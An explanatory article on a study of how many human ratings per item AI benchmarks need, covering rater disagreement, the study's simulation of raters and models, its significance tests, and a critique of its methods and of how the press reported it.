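# The Google Research study on how many human raters AI benchmarks need

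## Human ratings in AI benchmarks and what the study claimed

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples on which researchers compare AI models. Some benchmarks ask questions whose answers can't be looked up or calculated, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe, so researchers pay people to judge the examples and score the models against those judgments. Because people disagree and rating budgets are limited, whoever builds such a benchmark has to decide how many examples to include and how many people should judge each one. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) treated that decision as an optimisation problem. The press reported in April 2026 that they had found three to five raters per example, a common choice, to be too few.

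In a human-rated benchmark, an item is one test example, such as a comment or a chatbot conversation. A rater (the papers also say annotator) is a person who judges items. Researchers score models against the raters' judgments, which are called gold labels. Suppose a company wants to know which of two toxicity filters, A and B, is better. It runs both on the same comments and applies a metric, a formula that turns a model's outputs and the gold labels into a score. The filter with the better score wins if the gap is larger than chance would produce.

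An item with several ratings has no single label, so benchmark builders usually make one by plurality vote, keeping the most common answer as the label and discarding the rest. With two possible answers, this is a majority vote. Accuracy, the most familiar metric, is then how often a model agrees with the vote. In *Forest vs Tree*, the models also give several answers per item, so accuracy there is the share of items on which the model's plurality vote matches the raters'.

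This matters only where people can reasonably disagree. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts "What is the capital of Italy?" with "Is this comment toxic?", and the study's datasets mostly involve questions like the second. They cover the toxicity of social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensiveness as judged by people in 21 countries, and what job-related tweets reveal about work. People can also reasonably disagree about the quality of a text, but none of these datasets contains such ratings.

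The finding does not apply to mathematics problems with a known solution or programming tasks that software tests can check. It also does not apply to benchmarks like the one described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), where one prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the correct answer is four. Ten more raters could catch an error in the answer key, but their disagreement would not be informative in itself. Some questions are harder to classify. Whether a tweet reports a change of job presumably has a true answer, but a rater who has only the tweet may be unable to find it.

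### What a vote discards

If nine people rate two comments for toxicity, five might call the first toxic while all nine call the second toxic. A majority vote gives both comments the same label, so the benchmark does not record the difference. It then penalizes a filter equally for letting either comment through, even though four of the nine raters did not call the first one toxic.

The first label is also unreliable. If the wider population splits as these nine people do, three fresh raters would return a "not toxic" majority about 42 per cent of the time, and five would do so about 40 per cent of the time, so two extra ratings make little difference. A second team that rebuilt the benchmark with new raters would get the opposite gold label for such a comment roughly two times in five, even if nobody made a mistake. Pandita and colleagues therefore present the problem as one of reproducibility,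 meaning whether someone who repeats an evaluation gets the same result.

On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. The budget is the total number of ratings, N×K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research blog, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. One could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, which gives an overall sense of the food, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals, which shows what people think of particular dishes. If each of the 1,000 people tries a different meal, the first plan has N = 1,000 and K = 1, while the second has N = 50 and K = 20. Both produce 1,000 ratings. In the paper's title, the first plan is the forest and the second is the tree. Many plans fall in between, such as 200 meals with five ratings each.

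The restaurant comparison also reduces the number of people from 1,000 to 20. K is the number of ratings per item, not the total number of raters. The toxicity dataset in the study drew on 17,280 raters, yet each comment has only five ratings, according to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same four authors.

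### Where three to five came from

Pandita and colleagues write that conventional evaluations treat disagreement among raters as noise, if they consider it at all, and may combine three to five labels per item by plurality vote. They trace that number to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) and object that it comes from the literature on machine learning, not on machine learning evaluation.

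Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained strangers could replace expensive experts. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for small payments, and collected ten ratings for every item across five language tasks. In one task, people scored newspaper headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of one to ten strangers to find how many it took for the average to track the experts' scores as closely as a single expert did. Two strangers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness. Joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. Across all seven scales the figure was four, which is about as close as the paper comes to a rule of three to five. The 7,000 headline ratings cost two dollars in total.

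The objection seems right in substance, though the line between training and evaluation is less clear than it implies. Most of *Cheap and Fast* compares cheap labels with expert labels without training a system. One experiment does train a simple program to predict emotions from the words in a headline, and training on a single set of non-experts' ratings worked better than training on a single expert's on five of the seven scales. But Snow and colleagues never asked how many ratings it takes to tell which of two models is better, and there is no special reason to think the answer is four.

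They also worked mostly with questions that had a right answer. In one task, people had to say which sense of "president" a sentence used. One sentence was about the president of Egypt, but the expert label had marked the word as meaning the head of a company. Raters went nine to one against that label, which exposed the mistake. The comment that splits raters five to four is different, because no expert can say which four people were wrong.

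The habit has continued even though the circumstances that produced it no longer hold. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged long machine-written texts. Among the papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three, which was also the most common number (32 per cent), followed by two (20 per cent). These figures count the people in a whole study, so any one item may have had fewer ratings. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. About 30 per cent described how disagreements were resolved, most often by majority vote.

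### The case for keeping disagreement

Well before *Forest vs Tree*, some researchers had argued that minority ratings should be kept. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between raters who have each given their best judgment, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. This variation can come from an ambiguous item, an unsure rater, a real conflict of opinion, or a question with more than one correct answer. Chris Welty, who co-wrote *Forest vs Tree*, had made a similar case with Lora Aroyo in 2015, so the study comes from people with a settled view of what disagreement means.

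Some of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Plank reports that Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of their data for this task. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of disagreement over sexist language in Arabic, cites the same work for the finding that disagreement persists as more ratings are collected. If careless mistakes were the only cause, the ratings should increasingly settle on one answer, with only a few differing from it. On subjective questions, disagreement can also depend on who the raters are, since people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive.

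How to handle disagreement between raters depends on the kind of disagreement. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies these ideas to political science, recommends weighting raters by their estimated accuracy and settling on one label when a task has a verifiable answer. Where opinion divides along lines such as party, race or gender, it recommends keeping the full distribution of ratings. A dataset can contain both kinds of disagreement, and a benchmark that keeps every rating also includes careless ones. Plank concedes that telling errors from real variation remains an unsolved problem.

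None of this settles how many ratings to buy. Benchmark creators could publish disaggregated ratings, meaning every individual rating before any vote or average, and still collect only three per item. For model training, Plank listed the balance between the amount of data and the number of annotators as an open challenge, and guessed that richer labels might allow smaller datasets. Pandita and colleagues took up the corresponding question for evaluation. They asked whether disaggregated ratings have any value when the goal is only to find out which of two models is better, and how to split a fixed budget between K and N.

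### From preprint to press

Deepak Pandita, a PhD student, and Christopher Homan, a professor, work at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Flip Korn and Chris Welty are research scientists at Google Research. In a companion paper on numerical ratings from December 2024, Homan and colleagues wrote that even five to ten responses per item are not sufficient for many common metrics. *Forest vs Tree* then examined ratings in categories, such as toxic or not toxic, and based its conclusions on simulated ratings fitted to real datasets.

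The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 August 2025. The presentation took place on 25 January 2026 at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Singapore, according to the conference-talk site Underline (2026). The proceedings version, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), came out on 14 March. Korn and Welty's blog post followed on 31 March, and press coverage began on 5 April.

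The preprint's abstract makes two claims. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer could account for human disagreement on at least one metric, and "this minimal N × K almost always occurred for K > 10". The second claim means that, of all the designs that could reliably separate the two models, the one with the fewest total ratings nearly always had more than ten ratings per item (K). A design with five ratings per item might also work, but it would need more ratings in total. The paper's conclusion goes further and describes increasing K as "often a more effective strategy" than increasing the number of items (N). The proceedings abstract kept the sentence about the minimum unchanged.

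Korn and Welty write in one heading of their post that the standard of three to five raters "is not enough". Below it, they say more cautiously that one, three or five raters are "often insufficient", and that people who want dependable scores that reflect the range of opinion "often need more than 10 raters per item". The word "often" matters because they later advise in the same post that when the metric is accuracy, adding items generally helps more than adding raters.

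Press coverage kept the qualifier in some places and dropped it in others. The key points at the top of The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* state that three to five evaluators are insufficient and that "at least ten are needed", but the body of the article has "generally need more than ten". Turner's *New Google Framework Challenges AI Benchmarking Norms*, on the news site DIGIT, quotes the blog's "often need more than 10". The unqualified version comes from one article's summary, though that is probably the part many readers remember.

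Changing "more than ten" to "at least ten" matters little, but dropping "often" turns a tendency across datasets and metrics into a minimum for every benchmark. The researchers' own blog post had already presented the cheapest design as a necessary one. A team with five raters per item could conclude from The Decoder's key points that its benchmark is unreliable, but from the abstract only that it had probably not found the cheapest way to compare its models.

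## How the study simulates raters and models

To find the design that needs the fewest ratings, Pandita and colleagues considered nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and varied K from 1 to 500. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times because a single set of ratings can favour either model by luck. They simulated the ratings because testing a single design at the largest budget with human raters would have taken 50 million ratings.

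No public dataset has both enough items and enough ratings per item for this study. Testing K = 500 directly takes items with hundreds of ratings each, and testing K = 1 on the largest budget takes 50,000 items. Homan and colleagues faced the same problem in their companion paper on numerical ratings and judged that collecting such data would be prohibitively expensive. They also point out that a benchmark builder has to choose N and K before collecting any data. A simulator can help at that stage if its artificial raters disagree in roughly the way real ones do.

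### The real datasets

Pandita and colleagues modelled their simulated raters on five sets of real ratings. The largest, Toxicity, comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). It has 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Mechanical Turk workers rated the comments in batches of 20, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment got five ratings, which averages about 31 ratings per worker, so some workers presumably did more than one batch.

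Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They counted how many ratings it took for a comment's running average to come within 10 per cent of its ten-person average. Two ratings were enough for 37 per cent of the comments, and five were enough for 78 per cent. This is a lenient test because the first five ratings make up half of the ten-person average.

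DICES, by contrast, has few items and many ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters judged every conversation. Excluding 19 raters who did careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, leaves 104 ratings per conversation. For each conversation, raters answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". One "yes" made a rater's overall rating unsafe, and an "unsure" with no "yes" made it unsure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up by the same team, call DICES one of the rare datasets in which every rater judged every item.

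D3code is not one of them, although published descriptions suggest that it is. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) explain in *D3CODE* that each of the 4,309 raters labelled 40 items. Every item received at least 24 labels, including three or more from each of eight world regions, and the totals imply an average in the thirties, which is a lot by the standards of the field. *Forest vs Tree* describes the dataset as "4554 items, each labeled for offensiveness by 4309 raters", and Korn and Welty repeat the wording in their blog post. Taken literally, that would be 19.6 million judgments, more than a hundred times the actual number.

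The Jobs data come from *Understanding Discourse on Work and Job-Related Well-Being in Public Social Media* (Liu, Homan and colleagues, 2016). Liu and colleagues picked about 2,000 tweets that contained terms such as "boss" or "at work" and had five crowdworkers judge each one. *Forest vs Tree* uses the answers to two questions about the tweets. JobsQ1 is about the point of view from which a tweet gives its job-related information, and has five possible answers. JobsQ3 is about job transitions, such as a change of job, and has twelve possible answers.

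The Toxicity, JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 datasets have only five ratings per item, which is within the range that the study calls into question. All of its results for ten, 100 or 500 raters on these datasets are extrapolated from those five ratings. D3code directly supports simulations with somewhat more raters per item. Only DICES has more than 100 ratings per item, and it contains 350 items.

The datasets also over-represent hard cases. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more comments that pilot raters had disagreed on. Davani and colleagues drew half of their items from comments whose earlier toxicity scores were near the middle of the scale, and people in the DICES conversations were trying to cause trouble. These choices suit research on disagreement, but a simulator fitted to such data reproduces the level of disagreement found on contested items, which is probably higher than in an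 ordinary stream of comments.

### Simulating one conversation

The simulator assigns each item a set of probabilities, β, one for each possible rating. For a DICES conversation, the possible ratings are safe, unsure and unsafe, and β represents the share of a large population of raters who would give each one. Drawing K ratings independently from these probabilities simulates asking K people.

Since some conversations are more contentious than others, each needs its own die. The Dirichlet distribution describes the bag from which the simulator draws them. It has one parameter for each possible answer, and together these parameters are called α. Their relative sizes set the average share of each answer. Their sum sets how alike the dice are: if it is large, every die in the bag is loaded in nearly the same way, and if it is small, some dice strongly favour one answer and some another. Writing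 S for the sum, answer m has an average share of α_m / S, and the variance of that share from item to item is

(α_m / S) · (1 − α_m / S) / (S + 1).

For DICES, the study gives α = [5.22, 0.86, 2.75] without labelling the values. The order safe, unsure, unsafe fits the data, since Aroyo and colleagues report that just over 60 per cent of ratings were safe, 6 per cent unsure and 33 per cent unsafe. The values sum to 8.83, so the average simulated conversation is 59 per cent safe, 10 per cent unsure and 31 per cent unsafe. The standard deviation of the safe share is 16 percentage points, so it is not unusual for a simulated conversation to be rated safe by as few as 45 per cent of people or as many as 75 per cent.

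Suppose the simulator draws a conversation with β = (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), and K is 10. It rolls the die ten times to get the gold ratings, which might come out as seven safe and three unsafe. Then it rolls the same die ten more times to get model A's answers, perhaps six safe, one unsure and three unsafe. Model A's answers have the same probabilities as the raters' but are drawn separately, like ratings from a second panel of ten people from the same population.

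Model B gets a worse die. The simulator draws a set of noise probabilities, ϱ, from a second Dirichlet distribution and mixes them with the raters' probabilities:

γ = (1 − ε) · β + ε · ϱ.

Here ε, the perturbation, is the share of noise in the mixture, and γ is the resulting set of probabilities for model B. If ϱ is (0.10, 0.05, 0.85) and ε is 0.3, the safe share is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.52. The unsure share stays at 0.05 and the unsafe share rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Ten draws from these probabilities might give four safe, one unsure and five unsafe. Model B's plurality label for the conversation would then be unsafe, which differs from the raters' label, even though its probabilities still slightly favour safe.

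The simulator repeats these steps for N items, with a new β and ϱ each time (Algorithm 1 in the paper). This produces three tables of N × K answers, one for the raters and one for each model. The researchers run a significance test on 1,000 such sets to see whether chance alone could explain model A's lead.

The parameters of the second Dirichlet, which generates the noise, are all 1/M, where M is the number of possible answers. They therefore always add up to 1, and a sum that low produces very uneven probabilities. With three possible answers, one of them gets more than half of the noise probability more than 90% of the time. On each item, Model B therefore leans towards a randomly chosen answer instead of spreading the noise evenly, and sometimes that is the answer most raters would give anyway.

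Under the probabilities fitted to the Toxicity data, noise of ε = 0.3 reverses the majority answer on roughly one comment in six, so ε is not the share of items that model B gets wrong. The study tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and its main results tables use 0.3.

### How well the artificial raters fit the real ones

Pandita and colleagues chose α for each dataset by maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the values that are most probable given the data and a prior expectation about those values. The prior keeps the estimate from overfitting a small sample. To measure the fit, they compared each answer's share in the real data with its average share in the simulation and took the mean of the absolute differences. This error ranges from 0.003 for D3code to 0.087 for JobsQ3.

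The table lists these errors and what the published α values imply about the simulated items. The second-to-last column shows the standard deviation, across items, of the share of raters who give the most common answer.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Sum of α | Average share of the most common answer | Spread between items | Fit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2.7 | 51% | 26 points | 0.011 |
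| DICES | 3 | 8.8 | 59% | 16 points | 0.023 |
| D3code | 2 | 9.0 | 68% | 15 points | 0.003 |
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 1,470 | 71% | 1.2 points | 0.054 |
| JobsQ3 | 12 | 13,400 | 27% | 0.4 points | 0.087 |

The simulated comments for the Toxicity dataset vary widely in how much people agree about them. At least 90 per cent of the population agrees on about one in eight comments, while opinion on about a quarter splits somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40. The study uses only two answers for this dataset, so the researchers must have merged the five points of the original scale. They probably separated "not at all toxic" from the other four, since Kumar and colleagues report that 53 per cent of ratings were "not toxic".

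The Jobs items hardly differ from one another. In JobsQ1, about 71 per cent of the population gives the same most common answer to practically every simulated tweet. In JobsQ3, a question about job transitions with twelve possible answers, the most common answer gets about 27 per cent every time and the second most common about 14 per cent. A tweet about being hired would therefore get the same percentages as one about a dull shift.

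α can also be read as the number of imaginary ratings that the model starts with before anyone has rated the item. Under the Dirichlet, each real rating adds one to the count for its answer. For a Toxicity comment the starting number is 2.7, so after one person gives the slightly more common answer, the chance that the next person gives it too rises from 51 to 64 per cent. For a JobsQ3 tweet the starting number is 13,400. Even all five of the ratings that a real tweet received would barely change the chances, so in this simulation one rater's answer is practically no guide to the next rater's.

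That is hard to believe of real tweets. Liu and colleagues also asked their crowdworkers a simpler question, whether a tweet was about a job or employment. In the first round, all five workers said yes to 1,027 tweets and no to 270. About 73 per cent of the answers were yes. If every tweet had the same 73 per cent chance of a yes, we would expect about three unanimous noes, not 270. The question is different from JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, so this does not prove those fits wrong, but it would be odd if tweets differed so much on one question about work and not at all on two others.

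The study's measure of fit could not have revealed the problem, because it compares only average shares, which depend on the relative sizes of the α values. Multiplying every α value by 100 leaves the error unchanged but makes the simulated items almost identical. A small error therefore shows that the artificial raters use each answer about as often as the real ones do, but not that they disagree about the right items or by the right amount.

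For JobsQ3, even the averages are quite inaccurate. The mean error is 0.087 across twelve answers, whose average share is only 0.083. The differences add up to about 1.04, so roughly half of the simulated answers would have to move to a different category to match the real proportions. The same calculation gives 13 per cent for JobsQ1, about 3 per cent for DICES, 1 per cent for Toxicity and 0.3 per cent for D3code. The Jobs results deserve less weight for both reasons, particularly those for the smallest budgets.

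Pandita and colleagues also ran simulations with α values they made up, for two, three, four, five and twelve possible answers. Every value is 3 in the balanced versions, while the unbalanced versions change one value to 10 to imitate data in which one answer dominates. With twelve answers, the unbalanced values add up to 43, so the items vary much more than the simulated tweets. For questions with many possible answers, these invented distributions may be a better guide than the ones fitted to the Jobs data.

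### Where the simulator came from

The design goes back to *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan, Aroyo, Welty and colleagues, 2023), which examined how far one can trust a p-value from a single test set. The p-value measures how easily chance could produce the observed gap between two models. To check it against a known answer, Wein and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with five ratings each, a model A that matched the raters and a model B that did not.

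Wein and colleagues simulated ratings as scores between 0 and 1. For each item, the simulator drew a random mean and standard deviation, then drew individual ratings from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with those values. For model B, it shifted each item's mean up or down by a random amount. They found that methods using all five ratings generally came closer to the true p-value than methods using only one. They did not study how to divide a budget, and they left ratings in categories to future work.

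They also made the first attempt to fit the simulator to real data, using the Toxicity dataset. They looked at histograms of the comments' average ratings and of the spread around those averages, chose curve types that seemed to match, and adjusted them to minimise the error. The code became the *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, an open-source program with one script that generates ratings for a pool of people and two machines, and another that estimates p-values from those ratings. A setting called distortion controls how far the second machine's ratings depart from the people's. A public copy of the toolkit has two generators, one for normally distributed scores and one that rounds such scores to the points of a rating scale. Neither is the Dirichlet version, though the copy may predate it. Korn and Welty's blog post links to the simulator's code.

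Homan and colleagues then used the simulator to study N and K, with numerical scores and seven real datasets. They too chose the types of curve by eye. They also assumed that the ratings for each item follow a bell curve, because none of their datasets had enough ratings per item to show the real shape. The simulator moved any score outside the scale to the nearest end, which let it imitate the strong agreement that people show on extreme items. The paper that Homan and colleagues first posted in 2024 was not published until March 2026, in the findings volume of the computational linguistics conference EACL, so the published version cites *Forest vs Tree* as its sequel.

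*Forest vs Tree* replaced the scores with categories. This removed one assumption, since a list of probabilities can describe any split of opinion on an item, even one with half the raters at each extreme and nobody in the middle. But the researchers still assumed that those splits vary from item to item according to a Dirichlet distribution. With the values fitted to DICES, the share of people who consider a conversation safe forms a single hump around 59 per cent, and only about one conversation in a hundred is considered safe by 90 per cent of people. If the real dataset is a mixture of harmless banter and alarming exchanges, with few conversations in between, no choice of three α values will reproduce it well.

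### What the simulator leaves out

Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and call the effect of other kinds "an important piece of the puzzle". In their simulation, model B's errors on different items are independent. Real models tend to repeat the same mistake. A toxicity filter, for instance, might overrate the toxicity of every comment in one dialect. The chance of detecting such a flaw depends on how many comments in that dialect the benchmark contains, so a larger N would probably help more with these errors than with the study's random noise, though the study did not test this.

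Model A is also idealised. It reproduces the full spread of human opinion on every item, which no actual model does, and model B is the same model with noise added. A company choosing between two real filters would be comparing two flawed systems. Homan and colleagues say their version of the simulator is not meant to capture the complexity of real predictions. Wein and colleagues, who also kept model A perfect, suggested varying it in future experiments.

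Both models give K answers to each item, as the raters do. Raising K from 5 to 100 therefore adds 95 human ratings and 95 answers from each model to every item, and the results do not separate the two effects. Model answers are usually far cheaper than human ones, so a team could collect 100 answers per item from each model and only five from people, but the study did not test that design. Many classifiers also report a probability directly, such as a 70 per cent chance that a comment is toxic. The paper says its simulator does not handle these "soft labels".

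The simulation draws each rating independently, as if each person judged only one item, so it has no strict or lenient raters whose habits carry over from one item to another. In the real datasets, nearly every rater judged at least 20 items. The team's follow-up drops the independence assumption, which the team says can make a dataset look more informative than it is.

Nobody has checked the recommendations against ratings collected for that purpose. A direct check would require building several benchmarks with different values of N and K, including at least one much larger than necessary, to see whether the designs that did best in simulation also separate two models more reliably in practice. Pandita and colleagues write that this was beyond their lab's budget.

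## How the study decides that one model is better

Since model B is a copy of model A with noise added, the researchers know in advance which one is better. They want to know how large a benchmark must be to distinguish A's lead from chance. Each run of the simulation produces a score for each model, and the difference between the scores is A's lead. The lead varies from run to run, and in a small benchmark B sometimes scores higher.

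### Comparing the lead with luck

To find out how large a lead luck alone could produce, Pandita and colleagues use Algorithm 2 in the paper to simulate a second version of the experiment under the null hypothesis, in which neither model is better. For each answer from either model, the algorithm picks model A's or model B's probabilities with equal chance and draws the answer from them. Suppose model A would call a conversation safe with probability 0.70 and model B with probability 0.52. In the null version, both call it safe with probability 0.61, so any difference between their scores is due to luck.

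The method comes from Wein and colleagues, who considered the standard tests for paired data unsuitable. Those tests assume that a metric scores each item separately, but many metrics in language research do not. The tests also cannot account for variation in the raters' answers and in both models' answers at once.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a benchmark design gives model A an average lead of 0.04, and that luck varies the lead with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both the non-null and null versions. The program runs each version 1,000 times. In one non-null run, A leads by 0.04. About 23 of the 1,000 null runs have a lead at least that large, so this run has a p-value of 0.023. A luckier run with a lead of 0.06 has a p-value of about 0.001, because only one null run has a lead that large. An unlucky run with a lead of 0.02 has a p-value of about 0.16.

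The p-value for the design is the average over all 1,000 ordinary runs, which is about 0.08. The design therefore misses the threshold of 0.05, even though a typical run easily meets it. Homan and colleagues describe this averaging in their paper on numerical ratings, and the figures in *Forest vs Tree* are consistent with it. With 2,500 Toxicity comments and one rating each, model A's lead in accuracy is 0.040, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. An ordinary one-sided test on a typical run would give a p-value below 0.001. The average over all runs should be about 0.012, which is the value *Forest vs Tree* reports.

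The study's threshold is stricter than it looks. If luck has the same effect in both versions, the average p-value falls below 0.05 only when the lead is at least 2.3 standard deviations. With a lead of 2.3, about three quarters of individual runs have p-values below 0.05.

In another respect the test is lenient. The null version gives both models identical probabilities on every item, so it leaves out the luck of which items are in the benchmark. Two real models can be equally good overall and still make different mistakes. If one toxicity filter misjudges sarcasm and another misjudges slang, the winner depends on which kind of comment is rarer in the benchmark. Leaving out this luck hardly matters with one rating per item, because the randomness of single ratings is much larger. With hundreds of ratings per item, the rating noise mostly averages out and the leads in the null version cluster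 near zero, so even a modest lead between real models looks significant.

For JobsQ3, the question about job transitions, the lowest p-value on total variation (TV) at a budget of 250 ratings is 0.014. This result uses 240 ratings per item, so the budget covers only one tweet. The simulated tweets in this dataset are nearly identical, which helps explain the low p-value, but one tweet is too few for ranking two real models.

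### The designs in the comparison

The study's nine budgets are 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 ratings. K takes every value from 1 to 10, then every multiple of 20 up to 500. Excluding combinations in which K exceeds the budget leaves 282 designs, some with only one item.

Pandita and colleagues tested each design with four noise levels (ε from 0.1 to 0.4) and four metrics, which makes 4,512 tests per dataset. The metrics are accuracy, TV, Wins and KL-divergence. Wins counts the items on which model A's answer shares are closer to the raters' than model B's are, measured by TV. KL-divergence is another measure of the distance between two sets of answer shares.

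In the blog post, Korn and Welty give 100 to 50,000 as the range of N, the number of items, but in the paper that is the range of total ratings. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) also lists the paper's nine numbers as budgets. A benchmark with 50,000 items and 500 raters per item would need 25 million ratings, whereas the study's largest design with 500 raters per item has 100 items.

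### When the intervals and the p-values disagree

The study also computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for model A's lead. It uses the reverse-percentile method, which finds the range containing the middle 95 per cent of simulated leads and reflects it around the estimated lead. The reflection changes nothing if the simulated leads are spread evenly on both sides of the estimate. In the made-up example, the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.079. Researchers usually take an interval that excludes zero as evidence of a real difference, but the same design failed the p-value test. This is because the averaged p-value test requires a lead of 2.3 standard deviations, while the interval excludes zero at about two.

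The best number of raters, K, also depends on which of the two methods is used. For each dataset and metric, the paper takes the smallest budget at which any design reached a p-value of 0.05 and reports which K had the lowest p-value and which had the narrowest interval. The table shows both, with the K for the lowest p-value first.

| Metric | Toxicity | DICES | D3code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
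| TV | 120 / 5 | 80 / 7 | 140 / 7 |
| Wins | 1 / 1 | 20 / 1 | 60 / 1 |
| KL-divergence | 200 / 100 | 300 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The methods nearly agree for accuracy but differ widely for TV. Measured by interval width, the best number of raters for TV is between five and seven, close to the conventional practice the study criticises.

For TV on the Toxicity data, with a budget of 1,000 ratings, the p-value is lowest, at 0.015, with 120 ratings on each of eight comments. The interval is narrowest, at 0.067 wide, with five ratings on each of 200 comments. The paper lists a lead of 0.063 beside that width. If the interval is centred on the lead, it runs from about 0.03 to 0.10 and excludes zero, so five raters per comment would be enough to tell the models apart.

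However, the listed lead probably belongs to a different K. For accuracy on the same data, with 2,500 comments and one rating each, the paper gives a lead of 0.040 beside the p-value and 0.117 beside the interval. Only 0.040 matches what the simulator's published settings imply. The same calculation for TV with five ratings per comment gives a lead of about 0.036, not 0.063. The paper's TV results are consistent with a gap averaged over the possible answers, which is half the summed gap when there are two answers. With a lead of 0.036, the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.07, which only just excludes zero, and the averaged p-value should be about 0.06, just above the threshold.

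Calling five raters "too few" is therefore misleading in this case. Two hundred comments with five ratings each narrowly miss the study's standard, and 250 comments would probably meet it. The study could not have shown this because its next budget after 1,000 ratings is 2,500. Using 120 raters per comment makes the models easier to separate on the same budget, so its advantage is efficiency.

Even that advantage is smaller than the p-values suggest. With eight comments and 120 ratings each, model A's lead is 0.074, with a standard deviation of 0.03 by a rough calculation. That makes the lead about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for five ratings per comment. The null leads have a standard deviation of only about 0.017, because the null version leaves out differences between the models' mistakes. If the null leads varied as much as the ordinary leads, the p-value would be about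 0.04 instead of 0.015, and the larger K would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

Interval width is also a poor guide. For JobsQ3 at 250 ratings, one rating per tweet gives the narrowest TV interval, at 0.020. But the lead is only 0.003, so the interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.013 and includes zero. With twelve possible answers and one rating per tweet, both models usually miss the rater's choice and end up with nearly the same score.

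Interval widths at different values of K are also hard to compare because the lead itself changes. On the Toxicity data, the lead roughly doubles between five and 120 ratings per comment, although the models stay the same. With few ratings, random differences between the answer shares hide much of the real difference. Whether a benchmark can separate two models depends on the size of the lead relative to its spread, so a design with a wide interval can still separate them well.

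### Keeping individual ratings in the test

In a simulation, researchers can draw many sets of items and ratings. A team with a finished benchmark has only one set, so it must use that set to estimate how much chance affected the result. The bootstrap does this by repeatedly sampling the existing data with replacement, so each new version of the benchmark repeats some items and omits others.

Many teams average the ratings for each item before they run a test. Suppose five people each rate one comment 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while another comment gets ratings of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Both average 0.5. Five new raters could easily have given the second comment an average of 0.3 or 0.7, but a test run on the averages can't account for that.

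Homan and colleagues use a two-stage bootstrap, which resamples the items and then, for each item drawn, resamples the individual ratings and the models' individual answers. They compared it with three common tests that use averages: a permutation test, Welch's t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The comparison used simulated toxicity scores with a fairly small difference between the models (ε = 0.1).

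Homan and colleagues measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference. The two-stage bootstrap reached 90 per cent power with less data than the other tests, whether data was added as more items or as more ratings per item. All the tests improved with more ratings, but the two-stage bootstrap improved much faster. They attribute this to its use of the full spread of ratings.

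That explanation seems incomplete. Resampling the ratings adds a source of variation, which alone would make a significant result less likely. Part of the gain probably comes from the null version, which again mixes the two models' answers and so leaves out differences between their mistakes that the tests on averages keep. If so, some of the extra power comes with more false alarms, because the two-stage test would more often give a significant result for two models that are equally good but fail on different items. High power is useful only if such false alarms are rare.

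Earlier results do not clearly favour resampling at both stages either. Wein and colleagues used simulations to compare how closely the p-values from six resampling methods matched the true value. They recommended resampling the items and keeping all the ratings for each. In their version of the Toxicity data with a noise level of 0.1, that method's smallest error across the metrics was 0.006, compared with 0.039 for resampling both items and ratings. An error of 0.039 matters when the significance threshold is 0.05. However, both papers support keeping the individual ratings.

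The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* draw new items and new ratings in every run, so the recommended values of K assume an analysis that accounts for both. A team that collects 20 ratings per item but then runs a standard test on the averages may find its benchmark less able to detect differences between models than the study predicts.

### What "reproducible" means in the study

In their blog post, Korn and Welty call a design statistically reliable, "and thus reproducible", if its p-value is below 0.05. That inference would be wrong for a p-value from a single experiment, because a result that only just reaches 0.05 has roughly an even chance of being significant when the experiment is repeated, even if the true difference is exactly as large as the observed one.

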